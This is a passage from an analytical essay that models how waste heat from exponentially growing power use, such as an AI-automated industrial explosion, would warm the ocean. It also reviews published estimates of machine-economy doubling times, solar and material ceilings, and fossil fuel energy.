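At faster growth it becomes a poor one, and the no-loss formula becomes a good one.

| Doubling time | Equilibrium, no ocean | Two-layer model | Mixed layer, no heat lost |
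|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 144 years | 166 years | 67 years |
| 1 year | 4.8 years | 7.5 years | 6.8 years |
| 1 month | 4.8 months | 10.6 months | 10.4 months |
| 10 days | 48 days | 122 days | 120 days |

*Time for waste heat to warm the surface by 1 K, starting from 20 TW.*

The upper layer takes up more of the added heat than escapes to space when C/τ exceeds λ, that is, when the doubling time is shorter than about 4.6 years. Growth at 15% a year, the rate Nachtrieb and Smith take from AI's electricity use, happens to be almost exactly at this threshold.

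The feedback parameter is the least certain of the inputs, and its uncertainty dominates most climate forecasts. Chtirkova gives a range of 0.6 to 1.5 W/m² per kelvin across climate models. Over that range, the first kelvin of warming takes 152 to 175 years with 30-year doubling and 7.4 to 7.5 years with yearly doubling. The parameter matters little with yearly doubling because so little of the heat escapes in that time, even at the high end of the range.

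### Why the deep ocean hardly takes part

Below the mixed layer, much of the heat moves down by slow turbulent mixing, which behaves roughly like diffusion. The distance that diffusing heat covers grows with the square root of time, so reaching twice the depth takes four times as long. When the heating grows exponentially, the warming falls by a factor of 2.718 over a depth of

penetration depth = √(diffusivity × τ).

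Chtirkova fits a diffusing ocean to climate models and obtains a thermal conductivity of 350 watts per metre per kelvin. Dividing by the heat capacity of seawater gives a diffusivity of about 9 × 10⁻⁵ square metres per second. This is probably too high for the upper ocean, for which Chtirkova cites a typical value of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. The two values give these depths below the mixed layer:

| Doubling time | Diffusivity 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ m²/s | Diffusivity 9 × 10⁻⁵ m²/s |
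|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 185 m | 350 m |
| 1 year | 34 m | 63 m |
| 1 month | 10 m | 18 m |
| 10 days | 6 m | 10 m |

Even the largest of these depths is less than a tenth of the ocean's average depth. With ten-day doubling, almost all the heat stays in the mixed layer and the few metres below it.

Chtirkova shows that if heating rises by the same amount each year, the ocean behaves at first like a shallow reservoir, then like an increasingly deep one as heat moves downward. For an ocean where heat spreads by diffusion, with an average depth of 2,600 metres (the real ocean's water spread over the whole planet), this adjustment has an e-folding time of about 990 years.

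However long exponential growth has lasted, about half the heat has arrived within the last doubling period, and recent heat is still near the surface. The ocean therefore behaves as if it had a fixed depth. In the two-layer model, that depth is about 340 metres for a doubling time of 30 years, 91 metres for one year and 80 metres for ten days.

The two-layer model crudely assumes that this downward flow of heat is proportional to the temperature difference between the layers, regardless of how recently the surface warmed. In a diffusing ocean, recent warming makes temperature change more steeply with depth, which strengthens the flow. Chtirkova finds that the exchange coefficient that best imitates diffusion starts high and falls with time, to about 0.4 W/m² per kelvin in the long run. Geoffroy and colleagues fitted values from 0.5 to 1.1.

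If the deep layer is replaced with water through which heat diffuses down from the upper layer, the delay becomes 18 to 26 years for 30-year doubling and 2.9 to 3.2 years for yearly doubling, depending on the diffusivity. For monthly and ten-day doubling, the delay increases by less than 0.3 doubling times. The original delays are therefore slightly too short for fast growth, but not by enough to change the overall conclusion.

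Other simplifications probably make them too long. Warm water floats, so rapid heating from above would make the upper ocean more stable and weaken the mixing that carries heat down. In summer the mixed layer is often much shallower than 70 metres, and with a ten-day doubling time, winter would come too late to deepen it. The model also uses a single surface temperature for the whole planet, but most industry is on land, which stores much less heat than the sea.

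### The limit on how much heat can escape

A moist atmosphere can lose at most about 282 W/m² to space because, as the previous section explained, only its high, cool part radiates there. The calculations so far ignore this limit and assume that each kelvin of surface warming adds another 1.1 W/m² to the loss, however hot the surface becomes.

That part stays cool because the amount of water vapour that air can hold depends on its temperature. In saturated air, the height above which too little vapour remains to absorb infrared always has roughly the same temperature. When the surface warms, the air becomes wetter and this height rises, but the temperature there stays close to 266 K, at which a perfect radiator emits 282 W/m².

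Absorbed sunlight leaves about 42 W/m² of that limit for waste heat, a level that power use would reach after about ten doublings. With a constant feedback parameter of 1.1, Earth would reach the limit after 38 K of warming, at a surface temperature of about 326 K. This is close to the 330 K at which Balbi and Lingam place the moist greenhouse, but the agreement is partly luck, because the extra radiation per kelvin would change as Earth warmed and fall towards zero near the limit.

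Above this level of heating, Earth has no equilibrium with a liquid ocean, so the delay relative to equilibrium is undefined. The surface keeps warming at a rate that depends on heat capacity and on how far the heating exceeds the limit. The fourth-root formula does not include this limit. At 100 °C, it implies that Earth sheds 435 W/m² of waste heat, about ten times what the atmosphere could let through.

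A rough correction is to keep the two-layer model but stop the extra radiation from rising above 42 W/m².

| Doubling time | Surface warming when waste heat reaches 42 W/m² | Surface reaches 100 °C, fourth-root formula | Surface reaches 100 °C, two-layer model with limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 23 K | 403 years | 346 years |
| 1 year | 6 K | 13.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 1 month | 0.7 K | 13.4 months | 17.0 months |
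| 10 days | 0.2 K | 134 days | 186 days |

*Starting from 20 TW and a surface at 15 °C, with sunlight absorption unchanged.*

The last two columns differ because the fourth-root formula ignores the ocean, which makes its boiling time too early, and assumes Earth can radiate without limit, which makes it too late. When power doubles every 30 years, the limit on radiation matters more, and the surface boils about 57 years sooner than the formula predicts. With yearly doubling, the two errors almost cancel. With ten-day doubling, the ocean matters more and delays boiling by 52 days.

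The second column matters more in practice. With yearly doubling, power use would pass the limit when the surface had warmed by only about 6 K. With ten-day doubling, the surface would have warmed by 0.2 K, hardly more than the natural change from one year to the next. Holding power at that level would not prevent a runaway greenhouse, though the remaining warming would take years.

All these figures extrapolate the model far beyond the conditions that Geoffroy and colleagues fitted it to. Chtirkova warns against using parameters from one timescale to predict another. With a constant feedback parameter, her model roughly matches the energy imbalance observed today, but the imbalance grows by only 0.1 W/m² per decade, compared with a measured 0.45. Clouds could also change how much sunlight Earth absorbs by more than the 42 W/m² in question. The dates for fast growth are more reliable because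 they depend mostly on the heat capacity of the upper ocean, and each doubling of the heating error moves them by only one doubling time.

### Boiling 26 years after superintelligence

Naudé assumes that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, raises economic growth to 35% a year. Using the equilibrium calculation, he finds that waste heat would boil the oceans about 26 years later.

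In his calculation, waste heat must grow from 18 TW to 220,165 TW to bring the surface to 100 °C. That is a factor of about 12,200, whose natural logarithm is 9.41. Dividing 9.41 by the growth rate of energy use gives the time this growth takes.

Naudé makes an error in the growth rate. He assumes a correlation of 0.9 between economic growth and energy growth, and multiplies 0.35 by 0.9 to get 0.315. He uses 0.315 in his exponential equation, but writes it as 0.35 elsewhere and divides by 0.35 at the end. That gives 26.9 years, which he rounds down to 26. Dividing by 0.315 gives 29.9 years, closer to the "approximately 30 years" he mentions later in the same discussion.

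Multiplying by a correlation is also questionable. A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, which can be very different from how much energy use grows for each per cent of economic growth, the number the calculation requires. If energy use grew exactly as fast as the economy, at 35% compounded once a year, the answer would be 31 years. Naudé's equation compounds growth continuously, so a 35% rate produces slightly more than 35% growth a year.

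At a continuous growth rate of 0.315 per year, power doubles every 2.2 years. In the two-layer model with the limit on escaping infrared, the surface reaches 100 °C after about 29 years. The corrected equilibrium date is nearly right for the surface because the same two errors almost cancel.

By year 30, industry would have released about 2.2 × 10²⁵ joules since the growth began, too little to heat the whole ocean to 100 °C. That would take 5.3 × 10²⁶ joules, 24 times as much. If no heat were lost, the ocean would reach 100 °C around year 40 and boil away completely by about year 46.

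Even the date for heating all the water assumes that heat spreads evenly through it. At this growth rate, heat would diffuse only 50 to 95 metres below the mixed layer, so the surface would reach 100 °C while most of the ocean was still cold.

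## How fast could a machine economy double?

The world economy now doubles every 20 to 30 years. If machines did all the work with today's production methods, it could probably double every six months to two years. Some estimates that assume better technology are as short as days or weeks, but they rest on comparisons with animals or on calculations that cover only energy supply.

### The historical rate

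Naudé (2026), in *To Infinity and Beyond! Anthropocentric Stories of Innovation and Growth*, writes that the world economy, its population and its energy use have each doubled roughly every 35 years since the 1950s. That period is about right for energy but too long for the economy. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, gives average economic growth of 3% a year since 1900, which means doubling every 20 to 30 years. David Roodman, in an essay for the research funder Open Philanthropy, notes that world output in 2019 was twice that of 2000.

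Roodman finds that growth has sped up over the long run, because larger economies have on average doubled faster than smaller ones. Davidson uses "explosive growth" to mean 30% a year, or doubling every two to three years.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth. The lowest adds 0.12 percentage points to trend growth of 2.07% a year, which shortens the doubling time from 34 years to 32. The highest comes from the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks growth could reach 30% a year or even several doublings a year.

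### Robots that build robots

The case for very fast growth depends on machines replacing human workers completely. Factories can make more factories, but today each new one needs people to run it, and the number of people grows slowly. If robots and AI did that work, industry could produce everything it needed to expand. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would greatly raise the growth rate, even if machines did no research.

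Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates how fast this could happen. They call it a "rough research note" and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They expect AI to direct human workers at first. This might raise physical output about tenfold by making workers more productive, running firms better and moving more people into manual jobs. Robots would then take over the physical work and start to multiply.

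Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time of robots in two ways. One compares the value factories add each year with the value of their physical capital. In 2022, US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (their note has billions, which doesn't affect the ratio). At that rate, factories would take about two years to add as much value as their capital is worth. Better management by AI might cut this by a factor of two to four, so they estimate roughly a year or less.

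The two-year figure is used as a doubling time, but it is a payback time, and new factories would start producing before the two years were up. With continuous reinvestment, the doubling time is 0.693 times the payback time, or about 1.4 years. Wear and construction delays would lengthen it.

The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at the pace of the best workers might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to one or two years because the robots would also need new factories, and building those within weeks would be very expensive. They then shorten it to about a year because AI would do the thinking that people are now paid to do in making robots.

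Both methods use market prices, which would change a great deal in such an economy. The note is also inconsistent about its result, giving a doubling time on the order of a year in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, but solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high.

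### Growth of the whole economy

A more detailed estimate comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series by Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. He uses US input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. He adds data on the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, then calculates the fastest growth possible if the economy reinvested everything it made.

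Suppose a single industry uses up 50 cents of materials and 5 cents of replacement parts for each dollar of output. That leaves 45 cents to invest. If it needs 75 cents of capital to make a dollar's worth of goods a year, it can grow at 0.45 ÷ 0.75, or 0.6 a year. The doubling time is 0.693 ÷ 0.6 years, or about 14 months. Binder's model does the same calculation for all the industries together and finds the mix that grows fastest.

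| Assumptions, added one at a time | Doubling time, factories staffed day and night | Doubling time, factories never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and computers have a cost | 11 months | 7 months |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 12 months | 7 months |
| Equipment takes 1 month to install and buildings take 6 | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

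*Calculated from Binder's growth rates. "Staffed day and night" allows for maintenance and other downtime.*

The cost of robots does little to limit growth, and factories and power plants hold it back much more. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and does about $260,000 of work a year, so it would pay for itself in six weeks. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, a shorter version of his argument, adds that the cost of a given level of AI ability falls quickly each year.

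These results apply to an economy that has already specialized in growth, where machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1% in the United States today. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the transition and finds that energy production could not double within the first two years after full automation. With plausible construction times and savings, the first doubling takes four to five years and the second about half as long. Calculations that start with yearly doubling from 20 TW therefore leave out several slower years.

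Binder then looks for faster methods that already exist. An automated economy wouldn't need offices, and could build cheaper equipment that wore out sooner. It could also return to older methods that used more workers and fewer machines, since robots would make labour cheap. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, these changes cut the doubling time to between four and eight months.

If robots replace workers and industry drops the buildings and equipment that only people need, Binder's model gives a maximum growth rate of 1.15 a year with today's fuels, or a doubling every seven months. If solar panels supply all the energy, the maximum falls to 0.48 a year, or a doubling every 17 months.

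### Energy payback time

Solar power slows growth because today's panels take a long time to generate as much energy as was used to make them. This energy payback time is about a year for large solar farms. If all the energy from a set of panels goes into making more panels, the supply can't double in less than 0.693 times the payback time.

Binder estimates how short that time could become. Most of a modern solar panel's mass helps it survive decades outdoors, which is unnecessary if the economy doubles within months. He designs a plastic film that lasts one year, with two light-absorbing layers, each half a micrometre thick. Robots would unroll it over the ground and staple it down. A square metre of film weighs 100 grams and takes about 4.1 million joules to make. It produces 40 watts on average, so it generates that much energy in 28 hours.

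Cables, batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line raise the payback time of the whole system to 10.4 days. The factories that make the parts need energy too. In a fast-growing economy most factories are new, so the energy used to build them has been spread over little output. Binder's estimate of this extra cost rises with the daily growth rate g:

payback time in days = 10.4 + 154 × g

Growth can't exceed 1 ÷ payback time, so the maximum satisfies

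154 × g² + 10.4 × g = 1.

This gives a growth rate of 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Allowing for the time needed to process materials and build factories raises the doubling time to 16 days.

| Minimal solar system | Energy payback time | Shortest doubling time, including factories and delays |
|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no batteries | 1.7 days | 9 days |
| Power used on site, with batteries | 4.3 days | 10 days |
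| Power sent 1,000 km, no batteries | 12.3 days | 23 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, with batteries | 10.4 days | 16 days |

The doubling time stays between about ten days and a month when up to 12 days of transport are added between production steps. If the factories needed as much capital as today's, the system with batteries and a long power line would double in 32 days.

This limit applies to the growth of energy supply, and other industries could grow more slowly. If energy were free and everything else stayed as it is, Binder's model economy would still need more than five months to double. He thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but is less sure about vehicles, robots and computer chips, which have longer supply chains.

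The inputs are also speculative. Binder used Claude, an AI model, to help design the system and estimate the mass and construction time of the factories. Most would take two to three weeks to build. Tesla's Shanghai factory, which he cites as current best practice, took 168 days. One of the catalysts in the batteries would need to last a year but has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests.

More importantly for the ocean, the fastest system runs on sunlight, most of which would have warmed Earth anyway. Dark panels would add some heat by absorbing light that the ground used to reflect, but much less than a nuclear or fossil-fuel plant of the same output. The ten-day figure therefore can't simply be combined with the earlier calculations, which treat all power as new heat. Nuclear and fossil power do add new heat, and Binder thinks they could in principle also repay the energy used to build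 them within days or weeks. But nuclear plants are large and slow to build, and fossil fuels would run out. At the costs projected for 2030, nuclear power gives a doubling time of 17 months.

### Energy per kilogram

Davidson and Hadshar base their fastest estimates on animals. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so they suggest that machines might eventually double in days or weeks. They call this an upper bound on speed, but as one reader pointed out, animals didn't evolve to multiply as fast as possible, so machines might double faster.

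Another reader argued that the comparison is too favourable to machines. Animals eat material that other organisms have already made, so they need about 1 million joules (1 MJ) per kilogram to grow. Machine parts start as rock and need about 100 MJ per kilogram. Machinery that handles 1 to 10 watts per kilogram would take between four months and three years to process enough energy to copy itself. Someone replied that duckweed grows from sunlight, water and air and still doubles within days. But duckweed doesn't have to extract metals from rock and can't do most of what industry needs.

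Binder's figures partly support both sides. Chemistry sets a minimum energy for making each material, usually between a few and a few tens of MJ per kilogram, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than twice that minimum. But machines can be much lighter for the power they produce. Binder's solar film takes 41 MJ per kilogram to make and delivers about 400 watts per kilogram, which is why it generates the energy used to make it so quickly.

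The energy needed per kilogram also determines how much heat fast replication releases. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators*, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (2000) considered microscopic machines that copy themselves by consuming living things. He assumed they would need about 100 MJ per kilogram. If they worked slowly enough to add only about 4 °C to global warming, they would take around 20 months to consume the living world. Faster machines would run hotter and so be easier to detect.

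The same relation applies to ordinary industry. Making enough new machines to keep a stock growing takes

power = energy per kilogram × mass of the stock × growth rate.

If machines take 100 MJ per kilogram to build, expanding a stock of a billion tonnes takes 2.2 TW when the stock doubles every year and 80 TW when it doubles every ten days. Faster growth therefore raises power use even before the stock gets any larger.

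### The case for slower growth

New factories and power plants produce nothing until they are finished. Binder uses a simple equation to show how much this delay matters. Let a be the growth rate with no delay and L the delay in years. The actual growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−g × L).

With a = 2 a year, an economy with no delay would double every four months, and a six-month delay would increase this to seven months. Making the machines ten times more productive would reduce the doubling time to 13 days with no delay, but only to 2.4 months with the six-month delay. Doubling in weeks would therefore require much faster construction as well as better machines.

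Regulation could make the delays longer. Binder's faster scenarios assume no waiting for permits. In his basic model, a two-year delay for buildings reduces growth from 0.79 to 0.49 a year, which still means doubling every 17 months. An average delay doesn't capture the possibility that a government could ban a project or refuse it land. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, describes roughly yearly doubling as possible even under heavy regulation.

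Supply chains are harder to assess. A reader of Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* commented that tooling and supply chains have always limited manufacturing more than design has. In the comments on the first part of Binder's series, another reader argued that advanced computer chips could be the main bottleneck because their industry is very complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital needed and that a larger industry could compensate for long lead times, but that he hadn't studied this in detail. His tables group many products together, so a bottleneck in a single product might not show up.

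Some inputs would become more expensive. Binder estimates that poorer metal ores would reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year. Oil is a bigger problem, because building four times today's stock of capital would use up most of the remaining oil. If oil and gas production needed five times as much capital, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.58 a year.

People may also not want such growth. One reader asked who would buy a car every other day. Growth this fast requires owners to reinvest most of their output in machines that make more machines. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give an example in which factories could double every two years but use a quarter of their capacity to make other goods, which raises the doubling time to about 2.5 years. Binder expects competition to encourage saving, because after only two years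 a country that reinvested everything would have twice the output of a rival that started equal but reinvested half. This makes high investment more likely during an arms race than in a prosperous, peaceful world.

Many economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Binder replies that they are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, which may be correct. His model estimates how fast an automated economy could grow but doesn't predict whether anyone will build one. In a note on the crosspost of Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), the poster likewise says that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

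Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu take explosive growth seriously, but their review of the main arguments, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), finds that high confidence "seems unwarranted", partly because the models extend far beyond tested conditions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* calls their review and Davidson's earlier report useful thought experiments with limited methods. *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's argument that knowledge becomes more expensive to produce as it accumulates, which would slow the invention of better machines.

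Erdil and Besiroglu think physical limits are very unlikely to prevent explosive growth this century, because people use only about 0.01% of the energy that reaches Earth from the Sun. But power use would match that supply after only about 13 doublings, which would take 35 years if it grew as fast as output at 30% a year. The argument shows that explosive growth could start, but not that it could last for the rest of the century.

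### Does power have to grow as fast as output?

Economic output, measured in money, can grow faster than energy use. In recent decades the world economy has grown by roughly 3% a year and energy use by about 2%. If energy use kept growing at 70% of the rate of output, an economy that doubled every year would double its power use every 17 months.

That ratio probably wouldn't last. To hold for 12 doublings of output, the energy used per unit of output would have to fall to about a twelfth. The best iron and aluminium plants can cut their energy use per tonne only by about half before they reach the chemical minimum. Binder's solar system could use three or four times less material. Savings of that size would delay a given level of power use by one or two doublings.

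The mix of products would also change. Today's economy can grow through services that use little energy, but an industrial explosion would produce mainly metals, machines and buildings. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, metal production has 11 times its present share of output. Data centres account for only 0.5%, so even very large improvements in computer efficiency would save little energy overall. Binder uses energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size, which seems reasonable for this kind of growth.

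Efficiency could matter more if machines became lighter or lasted longer. But a fast-growing economy has a reason to make machines less durable, since cheap equipment that wears out quickly lets it expand sooner. People might also spend their new wealth on things that need little energy, such as software or medical research. Output could then keep growing after power use levels off, but that would no longer be an industrial explosion in the physical sense.

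### Starting from data centres

An industrial explosion that began in a small automated sector would start from much lower power use. The IEA estimates that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 0.055 TW, or about 0.3% of world power use. A machine sector of this size would have to double 8.5 times to reach the world total, and for most of those doublings its heat would be too small to matter.

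Data centres are only a rough starting point, because they can't build anything. Davidson and Hadshar say companies have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots. At Binder's figure of about 1 kilowatt each, these would use at most 0.0001 TW, nearly 18 doublings below world power use. But existing factories could make the first millions of robots, so robots wouldn't have to multiply from such a small number by themselves. In one of Binder's transition scenarios, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year.

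Outside investment helps in the same way. Binder considers an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes and also receives a fixed share of the existing economy's output. Total output doubles in about five years if that share is 13%, and in about 12 years if it is 0.1%. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 adds only about seven years because the sector's own growth soon matters more than outside investment.

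### When doubling gets faster

So far the doubling time has stayed constant, but it could shrink as companies learn to make robots more cheaply. Davidson and Hadshar assume that if robots become twice as easy to make, their growth rate doubles. They look at how many times production had to double in other industries before costs halved. For the economy as a whole it took about three doublings, and they expect it to take between one and five for robots.

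Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings. Twelve doublings then take

3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) = 5.6 years,

instead of 12.

| Doubling time halves after | Time for 12 doublings | Length of the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 12 years | 1 year |
| Every 5 doublings | 8 years | 3 months |
| Every 3 doublings | 5.6 years | 6.5 weeks |
| Every doubling | 2 years | 4 hours |

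If the doubling time fell smoothly instead of in steps, the three-doubling case would take 4.1 years. Without a lower limit on the doubling time, growth in this case would become infinite after a finite time, so the pattern has to break down eventually. Davidson and Hadshar extend it until robots use 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth, when there would be a billion times as many robots as today. The doubling time ends up at a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on the learning rate. A doubling time under a second is physically absurd, and there is no evidence from any industry of a learning curve that holds over a billionfold increase.

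Construction delays would also weaken the effect. In the earlier example with a six-month delay, doubling machine productivity raises the growth rate by only about 50%. For growth to keep accelerating at the assumed rate, the time needed to build factories would also have to halve each time. Smaller machines might help. A reader of Binder's third part estimated that a machine shop built at one-fifth of normal size could copy itself in about five weeks, because most of its processes would take less time. But some processes, such as heating in ovens, don't speed up in the same way.

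After 12 doublings in the three-doubling case, the doubling time would fall to 23 days, which is within Binder's range for minimal solar power. Starting from 20 TW, power use would have reached about 82,000 TW, and without heat loss the mixed layer would have warmed by 1 K after 5.1 years instead of 6.8. Starting from the power use of today's data centres, the same 12 doublings would reach only about 230 TW. But if the pattern continued, another 8.5 doublings would bring the sector to 82,000 TW in less than four months.

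## Can power on Earth grow far enough to matter?

Solar panels on all of Earth's land could supply about 6,000 TW, or 6 petawatts (PW), which is 300 times present power use. Power use would reach that level after 8.2 doublings. If it then stayed constant, the extra heat from the panels would warm the ocean's mixed layer by 1 K in just over eight months, assuming no heat escaped. Fusion fuel in seawater holds far more energy than this warming would require, although nobody can yet generate power from it.

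The doubling formula assumes that power keeps growing until the buffer is full. If power doubled at least once a month, it would reach the solar ceiling well before then, and most of the warming would come after that, while power stayed constant.

### Ceilings on power

The 6 PW figure comes from Binder, whose thin solar film would deliver an average of 40 W/m² at a sunny site. About 200 W/m² of sunlight reaches the ground there, averaged over day and night. The film converts 25% of it to electricity, and losses from dust, heat and wiring reduce that output by a fifth. Covering all 149 million square kilometres of land with the film would therefore yield 5,960 TW. This estimate is generous because it assumes that cloudy and polar land would produce as much as a sunny site, and it leaves no room for farms, forests or cities. Better panels would less than double the total, since even an ideal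 cell with two light-absorbing layers converts only about 46% of sunlight.

| Ceiling | Power | Doublings from 20 TW |
|---|---|---|
| Heat from radioactive decay inside Earth | 38 TW | 0.9 |
| Solar panels on all land | 6,000 TW | 8.2 |
| Solar panels on all land and sea, same output per square metre | 20,000 TW | 10.0 |
| New heat that Earth can radiate without a runaway greenhouse | 21,000 TW | 10.0 |
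| Absorbed sunlight | 122,000 TW | 12.6 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 173,000 TW | 13.1 |

The first row uses Balbi and Lingam's figure of 0.074 W/m² for radioactive heat. Binder considers wind and hydropower too limited to power a much larger economy.

Balbi and Lingam express their own ceiling on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by the logarithm of their power use. Humanity is now at about 0.73. Perfect panels capturing all the sunlight that reaches Earth would raise it to 1.12. They also calculate that a civilization would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable at 0.85 to 0.9. By their definition of the scale, that is only 320 to 1,000 TW, and their temperature formula gives less than 0.6 K of warming, so the range appears to be an error.

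How much heat the ocean has absorbed when power reaches a ceiling depends on the speed of growth. Rearranging the doubling formula gives

heat released = (final power − starting power) × doubling time ÷ 0.693.

| Doubling time | Mixed-layer warming when power reaches 6,000 TW | Mixed-layer warming when power reaches 122,000 TW |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.7 K | 55 K |
| 1 month | 0.2 K | 4.6 K |
| 10 days | 0.07 K | 1.5 K |

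*Starting from 20 TW, with all power counted as new heat and none lost to space.*

If power doubles every year, warming the mixed layer by 1 K takes 6.8 doublings, fewer than the 8.2 needed to reach the land-solar ceiling. It takes 10.4 doublings if power doubles monthly and 12.0 if it doubles every ten days, so growth that fast would reach the ceiling with most of the buffer unused. Warming the whole ocean by 1 K takes 12.6 doublings at the yearly rate, which happens to be the number needed for power to equal absorbed sunlight. At any faster rate, power would pass absorbed sunlight before releasing enough heat to warm the whole ocean by 1 K.

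### Heat from solar panels

The table above overstates the heat if the power comes from sunlight. Zhu and Zhu call solar power "thermodynamically safe", which is nearly true of panels on dark ground. On bright ground, panels absorb light that the ground would have reflected back to space, and all the light they absorb eventually becomes heat.

Suppose land receives 200 W/m² of sunlight and reflects 25% of it, absorbing 150 W/m². A panel placed there that reflects only 10% absorbs 180 W/m² and turns 40 W/m² of that into electricity, leaving 140 W/m² to heat the site. The site receives slightly less heat than before, but the electricity becomes heat wherever people use it. Earth therefore gains 30 W of heat for each square metre of panel, or 75% of the electricity delivered.

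Balbi and Lingam give a general formula for this:

added heat = P × (A − Aₛ) ÷ (1 − Aₛ)

Here A is the planet's reflectivity, Aₛ is the panels' reflectivity and P is the power they absorb. With A at 0.3 and perfectly black panels, the added heat is 30% of P. The formula treats everything a panel absorbs as usable power, but real panels convert only about a fifth of it to electricity. The added heat per unit of electricity is about five times larger, or 150% of the electricity in this example. The paper calls its heating estimate a lower bound partly for this reason.

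A more serious problem is that the formula uses the planet's 30% reflectivity, most of which comes from clouds and air, and panels on the ground can't absorb light that never reaches them. For panels covering all land, with a reflectivity (Aₛ) of 0.1, the formula gives about 20 W/m² of heating averaged over Earth's surface. Using sunlight at the ground and a land reflectivity of 0.25 instead gives 8.8 W/m², or about 4,500 TW. Even that is somewhat high, because clouds and air would have stopped some of the light reflected by the land from escaping to space.

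| Surface under the panels | Assumed reflectivity | Added heat per square metre | Share of electricity delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 0.06 | −8 W | −20% |
| Forest | 0.12 | 4 W | 10% |
| Average land | 0.25 | 30 W | 75% |
| Bright desert | 0.40 | 60 W | 150% |

*For 200 W/m² of sunlight, panels that reflect 10% and 40 W/m² of electricity.*

The heating effect of solar farms therefore depends heavily on where they are built. Panels in deserts, the obvious place for large farms, would add more heat than the use of a nuclear plant's electricity does, but less than the plant's total heat. Panels floating on the sea would reflect slightly more light than the water and cool the planet a little, though blacker panels would remove that advantage. Balbi and Lingam also warn that large solar farms affect local climate in complicated ways, and that studies have found both warming and cooling.

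If solar panels on average land supplied all of today's 20 TW, they would add about 15 TW of heat, a little less than the 17 TW that fossil fuels add now. The climate would still benefit greatly, because the panels would emit no carbon dioxide while running.

### Materials for the panels

Binder compares the amount of each element in his solar power system with known reserves of that element, meaning deposits that companies can mine profitably today. Dividing each reserve by the amount needed per unit of power gives the power at which that reserve would run out.

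| Element | Needed for 1,000 TW | World reserves | Power when reserves run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 3.1 million tonnes | At most 0.19 million tonnes | About 60 TW |
| Iodine | 91 million tonnes | 6.3 million tonnes | About 70 TW |
| Tin | 12.4 million tonnes | 6.0 million tonnes | About 480 TW |
| Nickel | 259 million tonnes | 140 million tonnes | About 540 TW |
| Copper | 884 million tonnes | 980 million tonnes | About 1,100 TW |

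Binder rounds these limits to about 100 TW for caesium and iodine, and 1 PW for tin. Without substitutes, the caesium and iodine limits would stop growth after fewer than two doublings. Both elements are ingredients of perovskites, the light-absorbing crystals in his film. He suggests extracting iodine from seawater at a higher cost and designing perovskites without caesium. Silicon panels need neither element, but they take much longer to generate as much energy as was used to make them.

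His own figures suggest that copper would become a constraint before panels covered most of the land, not after, as he thinks. Identified copper resources, including deposits that nobody can yet mine at a profit, total 1,500 million tonnes, enough for only about 1,700 TW, or 28% of the land. Aluminium could replace some of the copper, as it already does in his long-distance power lines. Nearly all the nickel is in the batteries, so factories that ran only in daylight could avoid most of it.

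Reserves also grow as prices rise and companies explore more, so these limits are less firm than the limit on sunlight. Recycling could be a bigger problem because the film lasts only a year. Once growth stopped, industry would have to recycle almost all of this material every year.

### How much heat is in the fuel?

Fuel doesn't depend on the area of land available, and all of its energy counts as new heat.

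*Energy Systems* (2018), a chapter by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, lists 51,000 to 108,000 EJ of fossil fuel reserves and another 354,000 to 587,000 EJ of resources, mostly coal, that companies might one day extract profitably. Together they hold 4 to 7 × 10²³ joules, enough to warm the whole ocean by 0.07 to 0.13 K. The reserves alone would warm it by 0.01 to 0.02 K. If the heat stayed in the mixed layer, all the fuels together would warm that layer by 4 to 7 K, and the reserves alone by 0.5 to 1.1 K. The carbon dioxide from burning the fuels would warm the planet far more than the heat they release.

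| Fuel | Energy | Warming of whole ocean | How long it lasts if power doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil reserves | 0.5–1.1 × 10²³ J | 0.01–0.02 K | 6–7 years |
| Fossil reserves and resources | 4–7 × 10²³ J | 0.07–0.13 K | 9–10 years |
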